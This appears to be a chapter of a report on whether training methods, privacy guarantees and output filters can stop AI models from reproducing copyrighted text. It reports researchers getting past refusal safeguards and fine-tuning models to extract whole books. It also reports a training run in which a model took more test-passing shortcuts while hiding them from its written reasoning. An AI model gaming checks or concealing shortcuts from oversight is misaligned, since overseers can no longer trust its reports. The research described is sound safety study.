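Here p(y | x) is the probability that the developer's model answers x with y, and safe<sub>C</sub>(y | x) is the probability that a model trained without C does so. At k = 0, the developer's model can't be more likely than the safe model to produce y, and each increase of 1 in k doubles the limit on p(y | x). The same inequality holds for the total probability of any set of outputs, so it limits the chance of producing any near copy of C as well as the exact text.

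*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* uses a yes-or-no version of this comparison, in which an output violates the rights in a work if a generator could produce it from the full collection but not from the collection without that work. This test would find almost no violations if applied literally to a language model, because the model can produce any text with some tiny probability. Near access-freeness avoids this problem by comparing probabilities.

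Suppose a safe model has a 10<sup>-30</sup> probability of answering a certain question with a particular passage from the newspaper. If k is 20, the developer's model can be at most 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) times as likely to do so, which limits the probability to roughly 10<sup>-24</sup>. If k is 100, the multiplier is about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> and the limit is above 1. Since no probability can exceed 1, k = 100 guarantees nothing about this passage.

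The limit also applies to each prompt separately. Suppose a user asks for the passage in five parts, and the safe model would produce each part with probability 10<sup>-6</sup>. With k = 20, the limit on the probability of each part is about 10<sup>-6</sup> times a million, or 1. The five allowances of 20 add up to 100, so the user could get the whole passage even though the model stayed within the limit on every prompt.

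A larger k can still be strict for a longer work. Vyas and colleagues trained an image generator on a standard set of tiny pictures plus many copies of two others, which they treated as copyrighted. With k at about 500, they estimated that the chance of an exact copy was below 2<sup>-7000</sup>, because the safe model's chance was around 2<sup>-7680</sup>. They drew 2,000 images from the protected model and found no copies. The parties can't judge a value of k without knowing how unlikely the safe model was to produce the work, because a value that protects a photograph may not protect a haiku.

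### Building a model from separate data

It would be hopeless to train a separate safe model for every work in a large collection. Vyas and colleagues get by with two:

1. Divide the training data in half, so that each protected work is in only one half.
2. Train a model on each half.
3. For each possible answer to a prompt, take the lower of the two models' probabilities.
4. Scale the results up so that they add to 1.

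For any article, one of the two models was trained without it and can serve as the safe model. Suppose Model A was trained on the article and Model B was not. When a user asks about an old scandal, Model A returns the article half the time. The rest of the time, it gives the same range of answers as Model B.

| | Model A | Model B | Lower of the two | After scaling up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
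| The article | 0.5 | 10<sup>-30</sup> | 10<sup>-30</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>-30</sup> |
| All other answers | 0.5 | Almost 1 | 0.5 | Almost 1 |

The combined model almost never returns the article, even though Model A did so constantly. For this prompt, k is only 1. The developer doesn't choose k, which depends on how much the two models overlap and can be different for every prompt.

A developer needs more models when an article appears in several documents. If a work can appear in up to six documents, the developer divides the data into seven parts of about equal size and trains one model on each, so that at least one part doesn't contain the work. The newspaper's agency story, which appears in six versions, would therefore require seven models unless the developer found all six versions and put them in the same part.

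Vyas and colleagues also describe a method that draws answers from a model trained on everything. The software checks how much likelier the full model was than each safe model to give an answer, and draws again if the ratio is too high. In the image experiment, this rejected 3.5 percent of the pictures, apparently just the copies. In a separate experiment with small language models, combining two models did not make their predictions worse. The average k per token was about 7 percent of the uncertainty in the next token, which suggests that long copies would be very unlikely. But this average is over random passages, and the models disagree most on memorised ones.

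*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) makes the approach more practical. Its small safe model is trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. A much stronger model, such as Llama 3.1 70B, generates the answer, but the software limits how far its probabilities can move from the safe model's. Each answer has a total budget for this movement, and any unused budget carries forward from one token to the next. The budget starts with a debt if the prompt looks like something the stronger model has memorised, such as the opening of a famous novel.

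These budgets add up quickly. Over 200 tokens, an allowance of 0.1 per token comes to 20, and one of 0.5 comes to 100. The main version by He and colleagues also limits the average difference between the two models, so a particular rare answer can exceed the limit. They also offer a version that limits the worst-case difference, which balanced copying against fluency better than the main version but balanced copying against factual accuracy less well.

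In tests on 16 copyrighted novels, the main method from He and colleagues could eliminate at least three quarters of the extra copying that the strong model did compared with the safe one. At such settings, web searches supported 53 percent of the claims in the method's biographies, compared with 9 percent for the safe model alone. The method slowed the strong model by only about a tenth. But He and colleagues say that the guarantee does not certify that an output doesn't infringe copyright, and that it depends on the safe model being free of copyrighted work. This is hard to ensure even with licensed data, because an openly licensed essay may lawfully quote a novel at length, and a safe model trained on the essay could reproduce the quotation.

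### Differential privacy

Near access-freeness limits only a model's outputs. Vyas and colleagues accept that the weights could encode the entire training set without breaking their rule. This guarantee might satisfy a judge who reasons as Alsup did in *Bartz*, but it would not help in Munich, where the court treated the memorised lyrics in the weights as copies. It also offers little protection if the developer releases the component models with open weights, because a user could run Model A on its own.

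Differential privacy limits the effect of training data on the weights themselves. Let M be the training procedure, which includes some random choices, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by a single record. The procedure is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if this holds for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

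Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e<sup>ε</sup>, apart from a small allowance δ, so nobody looking at the finished model can learn much about whether a particular record was in the data.

If ε is 5, the multiplier is about 148. Suppose training without the article would have a 10<sup>-30</sup> chance of producing a model that returns the article to a particular user. Training with the article can raise that chance to about 1.5 × 10<sup>-28</sup>, plus δ. The δ term may matter more than the multiplier. If δ is 10<sup>-10</sup>, the developer guarantees only that the chance stays below about 10<sup>-10</sup>.

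This guarantee is just as strong when someone asks for the article in five parts. The formula covers the model and anything people later do with it, including a conversation of any length, so the limit applies to all five requests together.

Repeated text weakens the guarantee because the formula covers only one record. If a work appears in six records, the developer has to apply the formula six times. With ε at 5 and δ at zero, the multiplier becomes e<sup>30</sup>, or about 10<sup>13</sup>, so a chance of 10<sup>-30</sup> can rise to 10<sup>-17</sup>. With fourteen copies, the multiplier exceeds 10<sup>30</sup> and the guarantee no longer limits that chance at all. A developer could therefore make an accurate promise about a routine council report that appears once, but not about the newspaper's most quoted editorial.

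Training with differential privacy also makes models less useful. *VaultGemma* (2025), which introduced the largest open-weight model then trained with differential privacy from the start, reports that a gap in usefulness remains. Chen and colleagues found the method a costly way to achieve near access-freeness.

### Four outputs that test the four properties

The table applies each property to four outputs and compares the results with the likely position under US copyright law. It assumes a fifty-word limit on verbatim copying and values of k, ε and δ small enough for the guarantees to be meaningful.

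| Output | Likely legal position | Verbatim limit | No substantial similarity | Near access-freeness | Differential privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A 120-word quotation in a book review | Often fair use | Forbids it | Forbids it, unless the terms exempt fair use | Makes it very unlikely, unless the safe model saw the passage elsewhere | Makes it very unlikely if the passage is in one record |
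| A close paraphrase of a scene from a novel | Probably infringes | Allows it | Forbids it | Makes it very unlikely, unless the safe model saw the scene elsewhere | Makes it very unlikely if the scene is in one record |
| A recognisable character | Probably infringes | Allows it | Forbids it | Gives little protection | Gives little protection |
| A common phrase | Lawful | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |

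Copyrighted characters, such as Haviv and colleagues' example of Super Mario, are the hardest case for the two mathematical properties. Anyone may draw a video game plumber, but a picture that people clearly recognise as Mario can infringe even if it matches no existing picture. Mario appears in a huge number of images, so a model trained without one of them can still draw him just as readily from the others. To protect him, the developer would have to train a safe model without any picture of Mario. Vyas and colleagues suggest grouping related works in this way, but they expect the grouping to be approximate.

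The quotation raises a different problem because whether it is lawful depends partly on the reviewer's purpose, and none of the probabilities in either formula account for purpose. A developer could relax the limit for reviews, but it would then need a way to distinguish real reviews from requests that use a review as a pretext for getting the text.

Common phrases cause problems only in edge cases. A three-word limit on verbatim copying would block "once upon a time", while a fifty-word limit would allow "E.T. phone home". *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) cites the latter as a short phrase that may be unlawful to copy because it captures the heart of the work.

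### How a near access-free model can still copy

Cohen proves that near access-freeness can fail badly, in two ways. One uses a single prompt that describes a work's ideas without quoting it. Copyright doesn't protect ideas, so a user who types such a prompt has done nothing wrong. Cohen's example is a request for rhyming advice about making one's way in life and coping with fear and loneliness, to which the model replies with the full text of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*

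The proof uses an artificial training method that indexes every work by a description of its ideas. In the earlier example of Model A and Model B, if Model A now answers the prompt with the book every time, it gives every other answer a probability of zero. The software takes the lower of the two models' probabilities for each answer, so only the book has a probability above zero. Model B gave the book a probability of 10<sup>-30</sup>, which becomes 1 when the software rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The combined model therefore always returns the book. This doesn't violate the theorem, because k is about 100 for this prompt, and the theorem guarantees nothing at that value.

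A strict k on every prompt would prevent this, but not the other failure, which uses many prompts. Cohen imagines two models that answer each prompt with a coin flip. The safe model uses a fair coin, which contains no copyrighted work, while the developer's model uses a slightly biased one, and the direction of the bias reveals one binary digit of the training data. With k = 0.1, the biased coin can land on its favoured side about 53.6 percent of the time. A user who repeats the prompt several thousand times can tell which side that is, move on to the next digit and eventually reconstruct the whole dataset.

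Cohen calls a training method tainted if, whatever the training data, a user who knows only the unprotected ideas in one of the works can apply a fixed procedure to the resulting model and get copied work more than 99 percent of the time. Such a user can't be at fault, because nobody could know the text of every work a dataset might contain. A definition that permits tainted methods is inadequate as a guarantee, and near access-freeness permits them.

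A chatbot built from biased coins is unrealistic, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in practice. But there is also some experimental evidence of weakness. Li, Shen and Kawaguchi attacked an image generator protected by a version of the method that redraws suspicious answers. By prompting it repeatedly with a picture's original caption and keeping the closest result, they raised their success rate from 0.4 percent to 13.6 percent. Cohen treats this as strong evidence, but notes that they fixed the share of answers to accept instead of k, so the original theorem doesn't directly apply.

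### Blameless users and the clean room

Cohen proposes to protect users who don't themselves cause the copying, and defines them using an idea from reverse engineering. A company that wants to make a product compatible with a rival's can put its engineers in a "clean room", where they get a description of what the rival's product does. Because they never see the product itself, they haven't copied it even if their design resembles it.

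The test keeps the user the same but replaces the real model with one trained without a particular work or anything derived from it. A user is blameless to degree β if, for every protected work left out this way, their chance of producing something substantially similar to that work, or to any other protected work missing from the data, is at most β. A training method passes if every such user's chance of copying any protected work with the real model is at most κ. The real user may send any number of prompts and may know the work's ideas or even own a copy of it, so the definition covers both situations in which near access-freeness fails.

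Cohen then proves that differential privacy meets this standard if the dataset is "golden", meaning that at most one item in it derives from any copyrighted work. A golden dataset could contain the cover of *Abbey Road* or one parody of it, but not both. If N is the number of copyrighted works that the data draw on, the guarantee holds for any κ at least as large as:

(e<sup>ε</sup>N + 1)β + Nδ

With ε at 5, N at 200,000 and δ negligible, a user's risk with the real model can be up to about 30 million times β. Someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a one-in-ten risk needs β to be at most about 3 × 10<sup>-9</sup>. A bestselling novelist who wants a risk of one in a billion needs about 3 × 10<sup>-17</sup>. (Cohen's own figures, 10<sup>-6</sup> and 10<sup>-15</sup>, are higher than the formula allows.) Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve a β of 10<sup>-6</sup> or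 10<sup>-9</sup>. A β of 10<sup>-9</sup> is low enough for the toast writer but not for the novelist, and at 10<sup>-6</sup> the formula guarantees nothing to either.

The formula overstates the risk because it adds up the risk from every work in the data, including works that the user's project could never resemble. For example, a realistic picture of a bird won't come to resemble the Cat in the Hat. Cohen expects further assumptions to improve the result a lot.

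The other requirements are harder to meet. Cohen thinks that building a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and that building one large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch is hopeless. The newspaper's developer might be able to build one for fine-tuning on a selection of articles, after removing every reprint and every article that quotes another at length. Nobody, not even the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen admits having no good argument that people can avoid the influence of works they know, except that they seem to do it every day.

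### Who would pay under Cohen's proposal

Cohen therefore suggests an indemnity that avoids judging the user. The provider would pay for an infringement if the copied work appeared too often in the training data. Experts for each side could search the data and testify, which is much easier than reconstructing what a user was thinking. OpenAI's indemnity, by comparison, excludes users who modified the output or had no right to use their inputs, so a dispute might require a detailed history of how the user made the work.

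In the newspaper case, the provider would have to pay if the chatbot returned the agency story that the archive contains in six versions, but not if it returned a report that appeared once. This gives the provider a reason to clean its data, and a provider that buys its data could make the supplier bear the cost of duplicates.

The rule makes sense only together with differential privacy. Ordinary training can memorise a text that appears once, so without differential privacy a provider could avoid paying for copying that its own methods caused. The proposal also concerns who should bear the cost, which may differ from who is liable under present law. The newspaper could still argue that a single copied article ended the developer's licence.

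### Can copyright be reduced to privacy?

Elkin-Koren and colleagues object to the whole approach because near access-freeness and differential privacy both limit a work's influence on a model's output, while copyright law often allows and even encourages such influence. Anyone may use a book whose copyright has expired, or take the facts and ideas from one still in copyright, as a US court held when CBS drew on Jay Robert Nash's theory that the gangster John Dillinger had escaped his reported death. Sometimes people may copy protected expression too. The rap group 2 Live Crew took a good deal of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" for a parody, and the Supreme Court accepted that a parody can be fair use.

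A mathematical limit on how much a model can depend on any single record could suppress all of these. If only one article in the archive reports that a mayor took a bribe, a model trained under that limit may be unable to learn the fact, even though the newspaper has no copyright in the fact.

The limits can also be too lenient. Elkin-Koren and colleagues discuss Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of Prince, on which Andy Warhol based a series of pictures. A model trained on Warhol's pictures could reproduce what was original in Goldsmith's photograph without being trained on it. A guarantee based on comparing models trained with and without the photograph would not rule this out.

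Near access-freeness lets the developer choose the safe model, including one that was trained on a song but learned only to parody it. Elkin-Koren and colleagues show that choosing such a model for the song alone isn't enough to permit the parody, because the developer's model has to stay close to the safe model for every work in the collection. If the safe model for some unrelated novel wasn't trained on the song, it will almost never produce the parody, so the developer's model can't produce it either. To permit the parody, the developer would have to choose safe models that were all trained on the song.

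Cohen agrees that nobody should reduce copyright to privacy but denies that anyone was trying to. On this view, a guarantee only has to be sufficient to prevent infringement, so it can be stricter than the law but not more lenient. Golden datasets are meant to keep the guarantee from being too lenient. If the data contain only one picture that derives from Goldsmith's photograph, whether hers or Warhol's, differential privacy limits the influence of that picture.

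That is a good answer to the Warhol example, for anyone who can build such a dataset. It doesn't answer the complaint that the standard is too strict, a drawback Cohen accepts. A cautious company might also accept losing some lawful quotations and parodies to avoid a lawsuit. The loss would be much greater if a legislature or court required every developer to meet the same standard, because the public would lose uses that copyright law deliberately permits.

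Cohen also concedes a separate legal objection from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann. A defendant who copied a work can't escape liability by showing that it would otherwise have copied the same text from somewhere else. The developer of a near access-free model did have access to the newspaper's article. The mathematical guarantee can make it rare for the model to output that article, but a small k is no defence if it does.

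Elkin-Koren and the three co-authors have since proposed with Adi Haviv that evaluators examine the outputs directly. Evaluators would ask whether an output is substantially similar to protected expression, whether the similarity is literal, whether it persists across varied prompts, and whether similar outputs would arise without access to the work. The last question closely resembles the comparison in near access-freeness, but here a person would weigh the answer alongside the other evidence. The newspaper's licence could likewise treat the mathematics as evidence, requiring the developer to report k or ε and leaving an arbitrator to decide whether a disputed answer had copied an article.

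## Can training methods guarantee what a model will not output?

A developer can make a model less likely to reproduce its training data in several ways, such as leaving material out or training the model to refuse. These methods have to achieve more if models memorise a lot under ordinary training.

### Some books almost whole, most hardly at all

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They divided each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens. For each passage, they calculated how likely a model was to continue the first 50 tokens with exactly the next 50, and counted the passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1 percent. This standard is demanding because even a model that gave every correct token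 a 90 percent chance would get all 50 right only about once in 200 attempts.

Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6 percent of passages drawn at random from Books3, but the share varied widely between books. Passages that the model had at least a 1 percent chance of reproducing covered 91 percent of the first Harry Potter book and 0.4 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta. The researchers also got the model to generate a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages of the Harry Potter book, starting from its opening words.

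How much a model memorises also depends on the developer's choices. By the 0.1 percent standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49 percent of *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size from other companies, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, had memorised about 4 and 6 percent. A developer's average rate and tests of other companies' models are therefore poor guides to how much of a newspaper's archive a model has memorised.

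These figures are lower bounds. The researchers extracted about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with prompts of 50 tokens, but nearly 80 percent with prompts of 800 tokens. The same model had memorised most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another plaintiff in *Kadrey*. Experts in that case never got more than about fifty words from any plaintiff's book, which is consistent with this finding because each of the researchers' tests covered only 50 tokens, or roughly 38 words. The finding does suggest that Coates had a stronger case about memorisation than Kadrey did.

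### Books from commercial models

Companies that sell access to a chatbot usually train it to refuse requests for copyrighted text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such safeguards work. In August and September 2025, the researchers tried to recover thirteen books, eleven in copyright, from four commercial models. They gave each model a short opening passage and repeatedly asked it to continue. Two models refused at first, so the researchers had to get round their safeguards.

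They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter book.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Refused at first? | Cost of the continuation requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes | About $120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No | About $2.40 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No | About $8.20 |
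| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes | About $1.40 |

Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank the models by risk. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the first chapter, so its low figure may reflect refusal more than memorisation. Harry Potter is an extreme case. Most attempts recovered 10 percent of a book or less, even though the researchers chose mostly books that Llama was known to have memorised. Claude, however, reproduced more than 94 percent of each of four books, including George Orwell's *1984*, which is still in copyright in the United States.

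The experiments show that a model can refuse an ordinary request for a book while its weights hold nearly all of it. Judges Alsup and Chhabria had no evidence like this when they ruled in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, about two months before the experiments began. The four models date from 2025, so the percentages don't describe what companies sell today.

### Leaving data out

The simplest way to stop a model from memorising an article is not to train on it. Microsoft did not train its Phi 4 model on whole in-copyright books. When Cooper and colleagues tested it on the Coates book, they could extract only four short passages, all famous quotations. One came from the King James Bible and another from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had presumably learned them from other sources.

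They also tested Llama models on books that came out after Meta had trained them. For one novel, they tried about 62,000 passages. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most likely passage had a probability of about one in ten quadrillion. If a developer has removed every trace of a work from the training data, the finished model is its own safe model in near access-freeness terms, so k is 0 for that work. In practice, nobody can prove that every trace is gone, because the newspaper's article might survive in a blog post that quotes it, in a court filing or on a pirate site.

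Leaving data out also defeats the purpose of the permission. The developer wanted the archive so that its model could learn from forty years of local reporting. If it leaves out the whole archive, it easily meets the output condition but has no reason to pay for permission to train. It could leave out only the articles most at risk, such as the newspaper's best-known investigations, but those may be the ones it most wanted.

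The trade-off is better when the developer doesn't want the model to have the knowledge at all, as with instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this approach on biology. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens, and removed text about potentially dangerous biology from the data for some of them. The filtering had two stages:

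1. Software searched every document for terms typical of research relevant to biological weapons. It kept documents that didn't contain at least two of them, which was about 92 percent of the main dataset.
2. A small classifier, trained on examples that experts had labelled, could then review the flagged documents and rescue the harmless ones.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and dropped every flagged document. Another version used the classifier only for the last part of training, where it roughly halved the share of documents removed. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

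The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless knowledge that stands in for more dangerous knowledge. It is easy to score well on such tests without knowing the material. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent on the original set, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version that didn't show the model the answer choices, on which the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

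The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best existing safeguards added after training.

That is a strong result compared with earlier methods, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run many more. The researchers think good data may be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. The dataset and tests they used cover only the stand-in knowledge, yet cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make. Their models were small and not very capable, so it is uncertain how well filtering works for the largest models.

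Retrieval restores much of what filtering removes. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. This matters less for information that is easy to search for, because a person who can find the right paper may not need the model's help to read it. But a developer that removes a subject from training and then connects the model to a search engine partly undoes the filtering. Likewise, in the newspaper case, leaving an article out of training doesn't stop the chatbot from retrieving and copying it.

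Retrieval could also help. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a company could give trusted users access to a database of the sensitive material while everyone else uses the filtered model alone. A vaccine researcher would then get back some of what the filter removed.

Filtering training data seems to enforce some limits better than others. When earlier researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents but fails for general tendencies that a model can learn from almost anywhere in the data. If they are right, filtering should work well against copying a particular article but do little to prevent market dilution.

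### Removing duplicates

A developer that wants to keep the archive can at least train on each article only once. Repetition seems to explain many of the results for books. The seven largest models that Cooper and colleagues tested had all memorised the same two parts of *Beloved*, both of which contain quotations that appear widely on the web. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports a strong correlation (0.70) between how many ratings a book has on Goodreads and how much of it models can reproduce.

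Removing duplicates removes little information, since the model still sees every article once, but copies are hard to find. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* searched two web collections, totaling more than 8 trillion tokens, for long passages that models had reproduced. An exact search missed about 90 percent of the passages longer than 150 words, while a search that ignored capital letters and punctuation missed only about 13 percent. Software that removes only exact duplicates would therefore leave many copies in place.

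Even perfect deduplication software can't guarantee what a model will not output, because a model can memorise text it saw only once. The software also has no good way to handle a famous sentence that appears in a thousand different articles. Deleting the sentence would damage the articles, and deleting all but one of the articles would lose everything else the deleted ones contain.

### Training objectives that discourage recall

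Developers can also change which predictions the training software corrects. Normally it corrects the model's prediction for every token in a passage. Goldfish loss, a method introduced in 2024, skips some tokens, and skips the same ones each time the passage appears. The model never learns the original tokens at those points, so it has to guess them when reciting the passage, and one wrong guess can make the rest of its output differ from the original.

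Suppose the software skips every fourth token and the model guesses a skipped token correctly half the time. A 200-token passage contains 50 skipped tokens, so the chance of reciting it exactly is one half to the 50th power, or about one in a quadrillion. A real model would guess some tokens correctly much more often. For instance, almost any model will continue "the Prime Minister of the United" with "Kingdom".

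"Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!" reports much less extraction with goldfish loss and little harm to the model's other abilities. The method makes training less efficient because the model learns from fewer tokens in each document. It also provides no mathematical guarantee against reproduction. A model could get every fourth word wrong and still produce text that a judge might find substantially similar to the original.

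### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy sets a mathematically proven limit on how much any one record can change the trained model. At each training step, the software limits how far a single record can move the weights, then adds enough random noise to hide that record's contribution.

VaultGemma applies differential privacy to records of 1,024 tokens, with ε of at most 2. Adding or removing one record can therefore multiply the probability of any result by at most about 7.4, apart from the small allowance δ. A short news report that appears once fits in one record and gets strong protection. A novel of 100,000 tokens fills about 98 records, and its hero may appear in all of them. For 98 records together, the limit rises to a factor of about 10<sup>85</sup>, so the guarantee gives the character almost no protection.

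The guarantee still holds after fine-tuning on other data, as long as those data don't contain the newspaper's article. None of the other methods that keep the archive in training has such a proof.

Training this way produces a weaker model. VaultGemma has only a billion weights, and Google judged it about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. A developer that wants to sell a leading chatbot would be unlikely to accept that.

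### Unlearning

O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtering with circuit breaking, a technique related to unlearning. The developer collects examples of text to keep and text to suppress, then trains small additions to the model that leave its internal activity unchanged on the text to keep and scramble it on the text to suppress. This takes far less compute than training a new model.

Judged only by question-answering tests, circuit breaking would have looked about as good as filtering. It did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions and somewhat worse when the model couldn't see the answer choices. It also stopped the model from using dangerous information in a paper supplied with the question, which filtering couldn't do.

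The difference appeared when the researchers fine-tuned both kinds of model on Wikipedia text unrelated to dangerous biology. The filtered models still lacked the knowledge, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. A company that fine-tuned a circuit-broken model on its own documents might unintentionally restore the suppressed knowledge. Using both methods together gave better protection than either alone, but no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text.

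If unlearning a person's address works like circuit breaking, a data protection authority that only asks the chatbot for the address could conclude that the address has been removed when it is only hidden. This experiment did not test personal data, but it gives an authority good reason to ask for a fine-tuning test as well.

### Refusal training, and how fine-tuning undoes it

Most commercial models rely on refusal training. The developer shows the model examples of requests it should decline, or rewards it for declining them, and the model learns to answer a request for a chapter of a novel with an apology or a summary. This training costs little and works well against ordinary requests, but the model may also refuse to provide a quotation that the law allows.

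Meta released its Llama 3.1 405B model both before and after the training that turned it into a chatbot, so researchers could compare the two. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* measures how much of a book a model can reproduce in runs of at least five matching words. The earlier version reproduced as much as 92 percent of a book, including one run of 2,680 words. The chatbot version reproduced between 10 and 25 percent. After the researchers fine-tuned the chatbot on Haruki Murakami's novels, it reproduced between 50 and 80 percent of a book by another author. Chatbot training involves much more than teaching a model to refuse requests, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of refusals, but the results show that the text was already in the chatbot's weights before the fine-tuning.

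The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, using 81 books by 47 authors. They fine-tuned the models to turn plot summaries into full prose, a task that a commercial writing assistant might perform. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never produced a run of more than 26 words that matched a book. Afterwards, the models could reproduce up to 85 or 90 percent of some books that were not in the fine-tuning data, including single runs of more than 460 words. The prompts described scenes but included no passages from the books.

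Those are the worst cases, and the measure is generous because it counts short runs of matching words and combines 100 attempts at each scene. In the tests on unfamiliar authors, coverage averaged about 49 percent, but more than three quarters of the words counted were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6 percent were in runs of 50 or more. The models would therefore have broken a licence that forbade more than 50 consecutive words far less often than the headline figures suggest. However, GPT-4o would have broken it badly with Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, where runs of that length covered 69 percent of the book.

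In tests on *The Handmaid's Tale*, models fine-tuned on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels reproduced about as much of the book's text as models fine-tuned on Murakami's novels. Models fine-tuned on machine-written stories reproduced very little. The models' original training data almost certainly included Woolf's novels but not the machine-written stories. The researchers infer that training a model again on familiar books restores its access to text it had already stored.

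A customer could do this by accident. When GPT-4o produced a matching run of more than 20 words, about 40 percent of the time the words came from a different part of the book than the one the prompt described. A publisher that fine-tunes a model on its own novels might thus receive another author's sentences without asking for them. Closed models can have this problem too, since the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini through services that their developers sell.

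Refusal training would not have resolved GEMA's claim in Munich about the copies inside the model, because memorised lyrics stay in the weights even when the model refuses to output them.

### When training hides what it was meant to remove

A developer might try to solve these problems by measuring copying and penalising the model whenever the measurement rises. But the model may learn to lower the measurement while still copying.

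Google saw this happen in a different setting. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which the company accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut means getting a good score without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it to spot shortcuts.

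Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a training run with a penalty that could depend on the model's reasoning. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, even though mentions of shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61 percent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end. In a similar run where the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention them less. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

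This was one small experiment, separate from any model that Google released, and it did not involve copyright. But a similar failure could happen with copied text. If the developer penalises sequences of fifty matching words, the model could learn to change a word just often enough to avoid the penalty, and readers would still get the article. A developer can guard against this by keeping some tests out of training, including tests for close paraphrase, and by giving the newspaper those results.

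### Which methods support a promise?

| Method | What it offers | Main cost | What defeats it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving data out | Measured evidence, and a proof only if no trace of the work remains | The developer loses the use of the data | Retrieval, and copies the filter missed |
| Removing duplicates | Measured evidence of lower risk | Small | Text that appears once, and altered copies |
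| Goldfish loss | Measured evidence | Less learning from each document | Predictable wording, and near-verbatim copies |
| Differential privacy | A proof for each record | A much less useful model | Text or characters that appear in many records |
| Unlearning | Measured evidence for the prompts tested, and neither proof nor evidence after fine-tuning | Small, with possible side effects | Fine-tuning, even on harmless text |
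| Refusal training | Neither proof nor good evidence about what the weights hold | Small, with some needless refusals | Persistent prompting and fine-tuning |

The newspaper's developer could afford to remove duplicates and train the model to refuse, and perhaps to use goldfish loss as well. It could then honestly promise a measured rate of copying under a stated set of prompts, but not that the weights contain no articles. If the developer also lets customers fine-tune the model, the newspaper should insist that the tests include fine-tuned versions, because a model that passes every test at release may fail after a customer fine-tunes it on a few novels.

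## Can filters and monitoring guarantee outputs after release?

A developer that runs its own model can check each answer before the user sees it and later search its records for copying that the check missed. Neither control changes the weights, so memorised text stays in the model, and both work only while the developer keeps running them.

### How a verbatim filter works

A verbatim filter compares what the model writes with a stored collection of protected text. A typical one works like this:

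1. The developer chooses the text to protect, removes capital letters and punctuation, and cuts the text into overlapping sequences of a fixed length, such as ten words.
2. Software turns each sequence into a short code and stores the codes in an index.
3. As the model writes, the software turns its latest ten words into a code in the same way and looks for that code in the index.
4. After a match, or a long enough run of matches, the software withholds the answer or makes the model continue differently.

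The developer can run the check while the model is writing or after it has finished. Chatbots usually display words as the model produces them, so if a filter triggers on the fiftieth matching word, the user has already seen the first forty-nine. Checking the whole answer before displaying it avoids this but makes the user wait.

GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types, has an optional filter of this kind. It compares each suggestion, along with about 150 characters of surrounding code, with the public code on GitHub, and hides the suggestion if they match. A programmer who turns the blocking off can instead see which public files match and their licences. When a licence allows copying with credit, like the one in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, this shows the programmer whom to credit.

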